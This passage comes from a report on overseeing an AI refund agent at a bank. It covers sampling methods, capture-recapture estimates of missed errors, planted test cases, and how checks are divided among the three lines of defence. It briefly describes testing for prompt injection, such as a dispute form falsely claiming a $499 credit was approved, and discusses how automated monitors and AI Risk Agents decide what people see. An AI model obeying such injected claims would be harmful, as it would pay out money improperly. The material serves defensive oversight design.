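| Complaints | Refusals and delays that customers noticed and disputed | Overpayments customers kept, and losses they accepted |
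| Reversals | Credits that the bank has already taken back | Errors nobody has corrected |
| Incoming requests | Wrong payments, wrongful refusals and requests without an answer | Credits the agent posted without a request |

Incoming requests are the best list to draw a random sample from, and ledger credits can serve as a second list for finding payments that no customer asked for. The bank could also use software to compare the lists in full, matching all 100,000 actions to show which requests have no outcome and which credits have no request. This would find omissions even if the reviewer didn't know the deadline, but it would not show whether a recorded refusal was right.

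Complaints and reversals cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because they include only cases where somebody already thinks something went wrong. They can still be an efficient way to find errors. If only five of the 100 wrongly refused customers complain, a reviewer who reads every complaint sees five of the errors, while compliance's random sample of 300 contains 0.3 on average. The OCC says examiners should consider complaints, among other things, when choosing cases. Reversals are less useful for finding errors, but they may show which mistakes recur.

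### Estimating errors from two blind reviews

A single reviewer's findings cannot show how many errors she missed. If she finds 40, the sample might have contained 40 errors, or 400 of which she recognized a tenth. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that one reviewer's counts alone cannot separate the error rate from an unknown detection rate. A bank can separate the two by having two reviewers check the same cases independently.

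*Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) describes the usual method for two people who proofread the same book. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose the disputes team and compliance both review the same 3,000 actions, and neither sees the other's results. The disputes team finds 40 errors, compliance finds 30, and 24 are on both lists.

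- The disputes team found 24 of compliance's 30 errors, which suggests that it recognizes 80% of errors.
- If its 40 findings are 80% of the total, the sample contains 50 errors. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same answer: 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.
- Together the reviewers saw 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about four remain unseen.

By the same reasoning, compliance recognizes 24 of 40, or 60%. Fifty errors in 3,000 actions would mean about 1,700 among the month's 100,000.

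These figures are rough. If the overlap had been 20 instead of 24, the estimate would have been 60 errors. In software inspections, analysts have needed at least four inspectors to get suitable estimates, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014). False alarms also distort the result. If each reviewer had wrongly marked five different correct decisions as errors, the counts would have been 45 and 35 and the estimate about 66, so somebody has to settle the disagreements before making the estimate.

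*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the capture-recapture method. Two are easy to meet here, because each action has a reference number to match and the set of cases does not change between reviews. The other two are that the two sources are independent and that every case has the same chance of detection. Polya called independence "an essential assumption", and reviewers with similar training may not be independent.

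A sample might contain 100 errors, 50 easy to recognize and 50 hard. Two reviewers working independently would each recognize 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The method estimates 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors. The reviewers have found 66, so the bank would believe that about eight remain, when 34 do. The estimate is too low because the reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. This increases the overlap, and under the method a larger overlap implies that both reviewers are good at finding errors. Unequal difficulty can make the estimate much less accurate than this. In one plausible case in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, the true expected number of remaining errors was 22 times the estimate.

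A blind spot that both reviewers share does not affect the estimate. Suppose the sample in the first example also contained 50 wrongful refusals that neither reviewer could recognize. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50, although the true number would be 100. The estimate would also be 50 if a larger sample contained 5,000 such errors.

The bank cannot tell from two reviews alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, because a third can reveal a link between the other two. A third review helps only if the reviewer can recognize errors that the first two miss. When reviewers tend to catch the same errors, as people in the same bank probably do, the estimate from two reviews is best read as a minimum.

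### Random, stratified and targeted samples

A bank can also improve its chances by changing how it selects cases, but the method limits what it can conclude.

| Method | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | An estimate of recognizable errors across the whole frame | Quick detection of a rare error |
| Stratified sample | Estimates for separate groups and, with correct weights, for the whole frame | A firm conclusion about a group with few cases in the sample |
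| Risk-targeted sample | Faster discovery of errors where the bank expects them | An overall error rate, or reassurance about other cases |
| Planted test cases | An estimate of sensitivity to the planted errors | The agent's real error rate, or sensitivity to errors nobody planted |

In a stratified sample, reviewers divide the frame into groups and draw at random from each. Compliance could take 200 of its 300 cases from the 5,000 claims near the deadline and 100 from the other 95,000 actions. If all 100 errors are in the deadline group, compliance has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, compared with 99% if it drew all 300 cases from that group. The other 100 cases give it some chance of noticing a common problem elsewhere.

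Compliance needs to weight each group's results by the group's size. If it finds three errors in the 200 deadline cases and none in the other 100, the first group's error rate is 1.5%, which suggests about 75 errors among that group's 5,000 claims. Treating the 300 cases as one random sample would give a rate of 1% and wrongly suggest 1,000 errors among all 100,000 actions. Even with correct weighting, the number of errors in the other 95,000 actions remains uncertain, because 100 clean cases are consistent with up to about 2,800 recognizable errors.

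A risk-targeted sample takes only the cases that look most likely to be wrong. The OCC calls this judgmental sampling and allows examiners to use it to find specific problems, but not to estimate how common they are. In one of its examples, examiners choose 24 loans from a group of 100 and find that the bank has accounted for five of them (21%) incorrectly. The examiners deliberately included the four riskiest loans, and all four were wrong, so applying 21% to the whole group would make the problem look more common than the evidence suggests.

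The PCAOB gives auditors more room for judgment. It accepts nonstatistical samples as sufficient evidence but expects every item to have an opportunity to be selected. It also says these samples are ordinarily at least as large as efficiently designed statistical samples. Under either standard, the disputes team could not review the agent's 300 largest credits and report the result as the agent's error rate.

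### Planting errors on purpose

Banks can measure reviewer sensitivity directly by adding cases with known mistakes to the review. A bank might give the disputes team copies of 50 closed cases with the decisions deliberately changed to wrong ones. If reviewers catch 40, their sensitivity to these errors is about 80%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 66% to 90%. The sample should also include correct decisions, since a reviewer who marked everything as wrong would otherwise get a perfect score.

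Planting known errors can show that reviewers miss a particular kind of mistake, which a random sample would hide. Suppose the bank plants 20 wrongful refusals based on the mistaken deadline and the disputes team recognizes none. The team then probably recognizes fewer than 14% of such errors. If so, it would find at least one of the agent's 100 real deadline errors in its random sample of 3,000 in at most about 34% of months, instead of the 95% the bank expected.

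The bank could also send the agent test requests from accounts it controls, much as Wells Fargo's undercover accounts exposed unauthorized debit cards. If the agent refuses a valid test claim and its reviewers don't notice, the bank has found a failure in both the agent and the review.

A bank that applies the 80% from its planted cases to real ones assumes that reviewers catch both equally often. The real rate may be lower, because real errors may be harder to recognize or reviewers may concentrate more if they suspect a test. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested AI reviews of 47 documents with planted defects, using judge models to decide which defects each review had reported. It also added six sham defects per document to measure how often the judges gave credit wrongly, and used those error rates to adjust its results for the reviewers' own findings.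 That adjustment relies on a similar assumption, that the judges make mistakes equally often on the sham defects and on the reviewers' own findings.

Many versions of the same planted case also provide less evidence than the same number of different cases. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a test that ran AI code review repeatedly on the same eight cases. Counting every repeat as independent made one difference look statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.017. Grouping repeats of the same case raised the p-value to 0.0625, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Likewise, fifty wrongful refusals based on one deadline would show how well reviewers know that deadline, but not whether they can recognize duplicate credits or payments to the wrong account.

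The largest limit is the knowledge of the person who writes the test. If she misunderstands a deadline in the same way as the agent, her answer key will list the agent's wrongful refusals as correct, and a reviewer who recognizes them as errors will lose points.

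## Assigning each check on a refund agent to a line

For every check on the refund agent, the bank has to choose who makes it and which rules and records that person works from. Few firms have an agent like this one, so the bank has few examples to copy. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of UK firms in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments, and that only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

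On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its 2020 paper on the Three Lines Model with a new statement of position that keeps the core structure. The statement defines second-line roles as providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the second line may carry out targeted reviews while staying separate enough within the organization to notice patterns and emerging risks.

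The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, objects that this definition fits too many people. Information security, the finance department and even production supervisors provide expertise and challenge, and the IIA no longer gives examples of second-line functions. He has a point, because a bank that compared each check with the definition would often find that two lines fit. It is more useful to ask who is accountable for the agent's results and who would be testing their own work.

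### The checks, from approval to audit

Two consultancies have proposed ways to divide the work. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* assigns behavioral testing to the first line, where developers check whether the agent can alter or delete sensitive data, whether it stops when a system denies it access, and whether hidden instructions can manipulate it. For example, a customer might write in a dispute form that the bank has already approved a $499 credit. The second line then verifies that the agent can reach only the tools it needs, and sets the thresholds at which a person must step in. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* makes the second line responsible for independent validation, approval requirements and minimum test standards. Both firms sell advice on these subjects, so their proposals are evidence only of what they recommend.

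The last column of the table marks each entry as required by a binding rule, recommended by a named source, or inferred here from the duties and cases already described. The OCC's Appendix D counts as a recommendation because the OCC issued it as guidelines. The FSB's advice, which leaves the choice of line to the firm, also counts as a recommendation.

| Check | Line | When | Data source | Evidence kept | Power to stop the agent | Basis |
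|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | First | Before launch, then at every action | The agent's login settings | List of permitted systems, log of denied attempts | Blocks the action | Recommended by IBM Promontory |
| Hard limits | First | Before each action | Proposed amount, customer's total for the month | Log of blocked credits | Blocks the action | Limits recommended by the FSB, line inferred |
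| Duplicate and screening checks | First | Before each action | Card records and ledger | Result of each comparison | Blocks the action | Inferred |
| Human approval above $500 | First | Before the action | Original card records | What the approver saw, her decision and her reason | Blocks the action | Approval recommended by the FSB, line inferred |
| Daily ledger reconciliation | First | Next morning | Ledger credits and incoming requests | Unmatched items and how staff resolved them | Head of disputes can pause the agent | Inferred |
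| Quality control | First | Weekly | Random sample of incoming requests | Review forms and corrections | Head of disputes can pause the agent | Inferred from Appendix D |
| Challenge before launch | Second | Before launch and after each material change | Card agreement, card network rules, new test cases | Test cases, objections and replies | Can refuse the launch | Recommended by McKinsey |
| Approval of limits and triggers | Second | Before launch and at each change | Test results and past losses | Signed limits, with reasons | Can refuse a higher limit | Recommended by IBM Promontory |
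| Monitoring of blocks, escalations and tool use | Second | Continuously | Logs from the screening and access software | Alerts and responses | Can order a pause | Recommended by IBM Promontory |
| Compliance's own sample | Second | Monthly | Incoming requests and ledger credits that compliance extracts itself | Working papers | Can order a pause | Monitoring required in the UK by the PRA Rulebook, separate sample inferred |
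| Reperformance of quality control | Second | Monthly | Card records and card agreement | Both results and the reason for any difference | Can order a pause | Inferred |
| Test of first-line controls | Third | Yearly, and sooner after a major change | Software settings, logs and traced cases | Audit papers and report | None, reports to the audit committee | Recommended by Appendix D |
| Test of second-line work | Third | Yearly | Compliance's working papers and original requests | Audit papers and report | None, reports to the audit committee | Evaluation recommended by Appendix D, reperformance inferred |

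Only one row contains a binding requirement, and it applies only in the UK. Internal audit is not part of the approval chain under either the PRA's rule on separation or the IIA's model.

Compliance extracts its own list of requests because a list from the disputes team would contain only what that team had decided to count. Compliance can take the list from the bank's mail and app systems, where customers' messages arrive before the agent reads them. The work is mostly getting access once and checking each month that the numbers add up.

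The bank should also decide in advance which changes are large enough to require repeating the challenge. Serine asks compliance to define what separates a material change from ordinary maintenance. For the refund agent, a new tool, a new version of the language model, a higher limit or any edit to a refund rule would reasonably count as material, while a spelling correction in a customer letter would not.

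The evidence column matters most for human approval. Serine wants a company to be able to show what the person saw, what authority they had, and what happened when they disagreed with the system. A record containing only the word "approved" doesn't include any of that. Serine also mentions that the EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Whether or not that rule covers a refund agent, six months is too short for a bank that is audited once a year, because half of the audited period would have no logs.

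### Who can stop the agent

The table lets the second line order a pause but not approve a refund, because it later samples refunds to test them. A compliance officer who approved a refund and then sampled it would be judging her own decision. She can pause the agent because of wrong refunds and still sample only decisions that somebody else made.

Restarting the agent takes more care, because if the officer declares it fixed, she then has an interest in finding that it works. The disputes team should propose the restart with evidence, and the second line should check only whether the conditions it set have been met. Auditors cannot order a pause, since running the agent is a management decision. But an auditor who finds a serious fault can call the chief risk executive the same day, and can go to the audit committee if nothing happens.

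If the bank stops the agent completely, employees must take over roughly 3,300 requests a day, which would take them about 165 hours even at three minutes each. Managers who know this will hesitate to use the switch. The engineers can reduce that hesitation by building a separate switch for each type of request, so that the bank can send disputed foreign purchases to employees and let the agent continue with late fees.

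### A refund that passes every check and is still wrong

Suppose a bank's card agreement promises that a customer who wins a dispute over a foreign purchase gets back both the purchase price and the 3% foreign transaction fee. Before the bank used an agent, clerks decided the dispute on one screen and returned the fee on another. When the engineers asked the disputes team for its rules, the team described only the first screen. The engineers wrote "credit the disputed charge" into the agent's instructions and built the same rule into the screening software, which compares each proposed credit with the charge.

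In March a customer disputes a $240 charge for a hotel in Lisbon that she had canceled in time. The agent correctly decides in her favor and proposes a credit of $240. The screening software lets the credit through because the agent has permission to post credits, the amount is under $500 and matches the disputed charge exactly, and nobody has refunded the charge before. The credit should have been $247.20, but the software would have blocked that amount because it doesn't match the charge.

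| When | Check | What the checker compares the refund with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Second-line challenge | The engineers' written rules | The rule looks correct |
| Before launch | Second-line challenge | The card agreement, with a foreign purchase among the test cases | The test credit is too small |
| At the time of the refund | First-line screening | The disputed charge | The amounts match |
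| Next morning | First-line reconciliation | The customer's request | One request, one credit |
| Within a week | First-line quality control | The disputes team's checklist | The reviewer marks it correct |
| End of the month | Compliance's own sample | The card agreement | $7.20 is missing |
| End of the month | Reperformance of quality control | The card agreement | $7.20 is missing, and quality control missed it |
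| Next audit | Internal audit | The card agreement | $7.20 is missing, and both other lines missed it |

The two rows for the challenge before launch involve the same people at the same time and differ only in the document they use. The document also matters after launch. If compliance tests its monthly sample with the disputes team's checklist, it will agree with quality control every month.

If the agent handles 400 such disputes a month with the same average price, the bank keeps $2,880 a month that it owes its customers. If compliance reviews 300 random cases against the card agreement and recognizes four in five of these errors, it has about a 62% chance of finding at least one in the first month. If nobody finds the error until an audit a year later, the bank will have shortchanged 4,800 customers by about $34,560 in total.

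The customer might notice sooner, because the fee is still on her statement. But her complaint may go to the disputes team, where an employee could look up the rule and reply that the bank has refunded the disputed charge in full. Compliance should read complaints about the agent before anyone answers them.

The first line could have found the error too. Finance staff could search the ledger for purchases that the bank reversed but whose foreign fee it kept, which takes one query and no knowledge of the dispute rules. But they wouldn't think to run this query unless they already suspected a problem with fees. A former clerk who remembered the second screen would have noticed the error immediately, and might have prevented it by being present when the engineers wrote the rules.

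Compliance reports the shortfall to the head of disputes, who sends disputed foreign purchases to employees. The engineers have to correct the agent's instructions and the screening rule together, because correcting only the instructions would make the software block every correct refund. The disputes team then finds the customers who were underpaid earlier and pays them the difference. Compliance tests the corrected agent with new cases, and the auditors should later ask why the challenge before launch did not include a foreign purchase.

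### When one line relies on another's work

The IIA's standards somewhat discourage this duplication. Standard 9.5, quoted in the IIA newsletter *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), directs the head of audit to coordinate with other providers of assurance and to consider relying on their work. The aim is to avoid duplicated effort and reveal gaps. In a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, also cited in the newsletter, 60% said their organizations had not started combining assurance in this way or were at an early stage.

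By comparing their plans for checking the refund agent, the three lines may discover that all of them test large credits and none tests refusals. Relying on each other's results is riskier. If audit relies on compliance, and compliance took its checklist from the disputes team, a single misunderstanding would lead all three to tell the board that the $240 refund was correct. The auditors could guard against this by using the card agreement to decide perhaps 30 of compliance's cases again before relying on the rest. At 15 minutes a case, that takes less than eight hours.

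The lines can therefore share schedules, findings and definitions of risk without much danger. They should be slower to share lists of correct answers.

### Should the second line approve single transactions?

Some banks let second-line staff decide individual cases in other fields. A credit officer in the risk function may have to approve a large loan, and compliance staff may decide whether to release a payment that a sanctions check has stopped. This makes sense because the lender who brought in the customer may be paid for making the loan, the decision needs expertise that the business lacks, and the bank may be unable to reverse a payment to a sanctioned person. The cases are also few enough for specialists to examine properly.

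However, these specialists then lose the independence they need to test the same decisions. *The Three Lines in 2026*, by the risk-software vendor Protecht, proposes that line 1 makes decisions, line 2 improves their quality and line 3 provides assurance over how people make them. On that view, a fraud-risk officer who approves a $900 credit is doing first-line work. *Three Lines*, from the consultancy blog banking.vision, lists operational activities in the second line among the weaknesses that audits repeatedly reveal. In the UK, as described earlier, compliance staff may not take part in the services they monitor.

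A bank can reduce the conflict by splitting the second line into one team that approves and another that tests the approvals, each with its own manager below the chief risk executive. This works at a large bank, but the bank has to pay for two groups of specialists, and the testers may be reluctant to criticize colleagues they know well. Internal audit should then test these approvals more often, because it is the only group with no connection to them.

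For the refund agent, the reasons for second-line approval are weak. A $900 credit is small, a supervisor can learn to judge it, and the bank can give her a reason to be careful by basing her bonus on errors as well as the backlog. The supervisor should therefore approve the credits. She can ask the fraud-risk officer for advice on a suspicious case, provided the officer records the advice and leaves that case out of the officer's own tests. The answer could change if the bank let the agent send money abroad. A specialist would then need to decide on payments stopped by the sanctions check, and the bank would need separate people to test those decisions.

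### Testing teams inside the business

Many banks put a group of AI specialists between the business and the risk department. McKinsey reports that 90% of banks in one of its studies have a central function or center of excellence for AI, and says such a group is often a "1.5-line". The group gives business units shared standards, tools and technical help, and builds limits into the software they all use. McKinsey still leaves independent oversight with the second line.

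The term is still unfortunate because it suggests that the center is half independent. A center that builds the screening software has a stake in that software working. The engineers who wrote the rule about the disputed charge could easily work in such a center, and a mistake there could spread to agents in every department that uses its tools. The center's tests are useful, but the bank should report them to the board as first-line work.

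It is harder to decide whether compliance testers may sit in the business. *AI governance for financial services firms*, an undated advisory note, calls it unclear whether the second line should be within or outside the business area that uses the model. A tester who sits with the disputes staff hears about a new type of claim on the day it appears and can ask how the second screen works. But she also learns the team's habits and may come to see the agent as the team does.

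Who decides what a tester tests matters more than where she sits, as the cut-off at Wells Fargo showed. A tester in the disputes department can stay independent if compliance hires her, pays her and chooses her sample, and if her report reaches the chief risk executive without the head of disputes editing it. The bank could also move her to another department every year or two, but it would lose some of the knowledge she had gained, so it should not rotate all its testers at once.

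If the head of disputes controls the sample or the tester's bonus, the work is quality control, whatever the bank calls it. The bank should keep the team if the team finds errors, but it still needs someone else to do the compliance testing.

### AI agents in the second line

Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* goes further and proposes that AI agents do much of the second line's work. It argues that a bank that wants to deploy thousands or tens of thousands of agents cannot have people assess each one at today's speed. The second-line agents would assess whether a proposed use may go live, but would not approve individual refunds.

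The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The owner of the proposed agent fills in a structured record, called the Specification, covering the business purpose, technology, data, risks and controls. Guidance Agents help to complete it.
2. Second-line Risk Agents read the Specification and rate the risks before any controls, with a separate agent for each type of risk.
3. Control Design Agents help the owner choose controls.
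4. Risk Agents judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send exceptional cases to human reviewers.
5. The bank's deployment software checks that the approval exists, releases the agent and sets up its monitoring.

This would probably improve on practice at the firms where the FCA found no formal process for approving uses of AI. A Risk Agent that checks every Specification for who can stop the agent is better than a committee that nobody consults. It can also repeat the whole assessment whenever the Specification changes, which suits agents whose instructions change every week.

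The Lisbon refund shows the weakness of relying on the Specification alone. Deloitte suggests a practical measure of success: whether human reviewers can reach a decision from the Specification without going back to the owner. But the refund agent's Specification would contain the rule "credit the disputed charge", and a Risk Agent or a person who read only that record would find a clear rule, a matching control and no problem. A Risk Agent would be more useful if it also received the card agreement and had to list every difference between the two documents. Language models may be well suited to this comparison, and it would cost the bank very little.

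An opposing view is that automated monitoring isn't a second-line function at all, because a line consists of people who are accountable for their judgments. The consultancies' proposals partly support this view, because they divide monitoring differently. IBM Promontory places real-time monitoring of agents in the second line, while McKinsey lists monitoring among the first line's duties and has the second line monitor risk across the whole portfolio. The same dashboard could belong to either line, depending on who chooses what it measures, who can change the threshold for an alert, and who has to act on an alert. If the engineers who built the refund agent can raise that threshold without asking anyone, the monitor is a first-line control even if it runs on compliance's computers.

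Deloitte accepts much of this. People would remain accountable for the Risk Agents' decisions, judge very high-risk uses themselves and, "for now", provide independent assurance. The disagreement is mainly about ordinary cases, which the Risk Agents would decide without a person. The Risk Agents would also choose which cases to escalate, and so which ones people see. If a Risk Agent assesses 1,000 proposed uses a year and escalates 50, the human risk staff should also assess a random sample of the other 950, working from the original documents without seeing the Risk Agent's conclusions.

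The Risk Agents may also share mistakes with the agents they assess, as the experiments on language models suggest. In the UK survey, the three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the relationships with model providers that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin. This concentration makes shared mistakes more likely, because a bank could easily run its refund agent and its Risk Agent on the same model without anyone choosing to.

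Deloitte would put the Risk Agents through the same approval process as other agents. That is sensible as long as people make the decision, because having one Risk Agent approve another would add a step without adding independent judgment.

### Testers who know the process less well

The disputes team can object that independent testers don't understand disputes. A compliance officer who has never handled one may miss an obvious error or waste the team's time with false alarms. Qualified testers are in short supply. In McKinsey's survey of European banks, 25% had built dedicated validation teams for generative and agentic AI, and only 4% had built dedicated validation tools.

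A second reviewer who knows less than the first can still catch more of the remaining errors than another expert would, if their knowledge comes from a different source. Suppose that in one month the agent makes 1,000 ordinary errors and 400 errors like the Lisbon refund, and that the disputes team reviews everything. The team finds 90% of the ordinary errors and none of the others, so 500 errors remain. A second expert from the same team, with the same catch rates, would find 90 of them. An outsider who works from the card agreement and recognizes only 60% of either type would find 300.

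The comparison depends on the outsider recognizing 60% of each type of error. If she recognized only 15%, she would find 75 errors, fewer than the second expert. The bank therefore has to give its testers some knowledge of the process.

- **Borrow an experienced clerk.** Compliance can take on a disputes clerk for a year. She knows where the difficult cases are, but she brings the team's beliefs with her and should not test decisions or rules she worked on. The disputes team also loses a good employee.
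- **Train testers from the original rules.** Compliance staff can learn the card agreement and the network's rules directly, without the disputes team's summary. If five testers each spent 40 hours a year on this, it would cost 200 hours, and some would leave and take the knowledge with them.
- **Let the disputes team reply.** The tester decides each case alone and records her answer. The team then sees the disagreements and can explain what she misunderstood. With 30 disagreements a month and half an hour for two people on each, this takes 30 hours. It also gives the team a chance to talk her out of a correct finding, so the bank should keep her first answer on file.
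- **Hire a specialist for the answers.** An outside expert in card disputes can write the correct decisions for a set of test cases once a year. This is expensive per case but cheap overall, and the expert has not learned the rules from the bank.

Letting the team reply is probably the best place to start, because it makes the testers better and produces a list of points where the two groups read the rules differently. In the Lisbon case, the disputes team might answer that clerks always returned the fee on the other screen, which would reveal the cause of the error.

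### How a small bank can adapt the split

A small bank may have one compliance officer and no internal auditors of its own. Mims says the updated IIA model is meant for organizations of different sizes. In its comments on the draft, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) noted that organizations may combine or distribute responsibilities differently depending on their size, and warned that overlapping roles create a risk of self-review. In the UK, the FCA's October publication has a section for smaller firms in each of its three areas, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

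Suppose a small bank's agent handles 2,000 requests a month. At three minutes each, an employee could approve every decision in 100 hours, less than one full-time job. The small bank can then use a control that would need 36 people at the large bank. For the first year, it might have the agent prepare each decision and an employee approve it. The employee may stop reading carefully after the first few hundred, so someone still has to check completed cases.

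The bank could divide the rest of the work among the people it has:

- The operations manager owns the agent, sets its permissions and reviews a few cases each week.
- A bookkeeper who does not handle refunds matches the day's credits with the day's requests.
- The compliance officer approves the limits but no refunds. Each month she takes 30 cases from the incoming requests and decides them again from the card agreement, which needs about seven and a half hours.
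- An outside audit firm tests both sets of reviews once a year and reports to the board.

The compliance officer cannot conclude much about one month from thirty cases, but she can pool 300 over ten months if the agent does not change. If the bank buys its agent from a vendor, she can use the vendor's test results but still needs her own cases, because the vendor has probably never read this bank's card agreement.

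Some small banks will give second-line duties to the head of internal audit. The IIA accepts this if safeguards protect audit's independence. Its August newsletter cites a survey and reports that 80% of the audit and risk professionals who responded saw no risk to that independence when the second and third lines share duties. They were judging their own profession, so a board might want other evidence. If the head of audit draws the monthly sample, an outside firm should audit the sampling.

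If the bank has too few staff to fill even these roles, the compliance officer may have to approve some refunds, for example while the operations manager is on vacation. She should keep a list of those refunds, leave them out of her sample and give the list to the outside auditors. A UK bank would first have to check whether the PRA's allowance for small firms covers her approving refunds. The bank should give up almost any other part of the arrangement before it stops having someone who did not write the agent's rules decide some cases again from the original documents.
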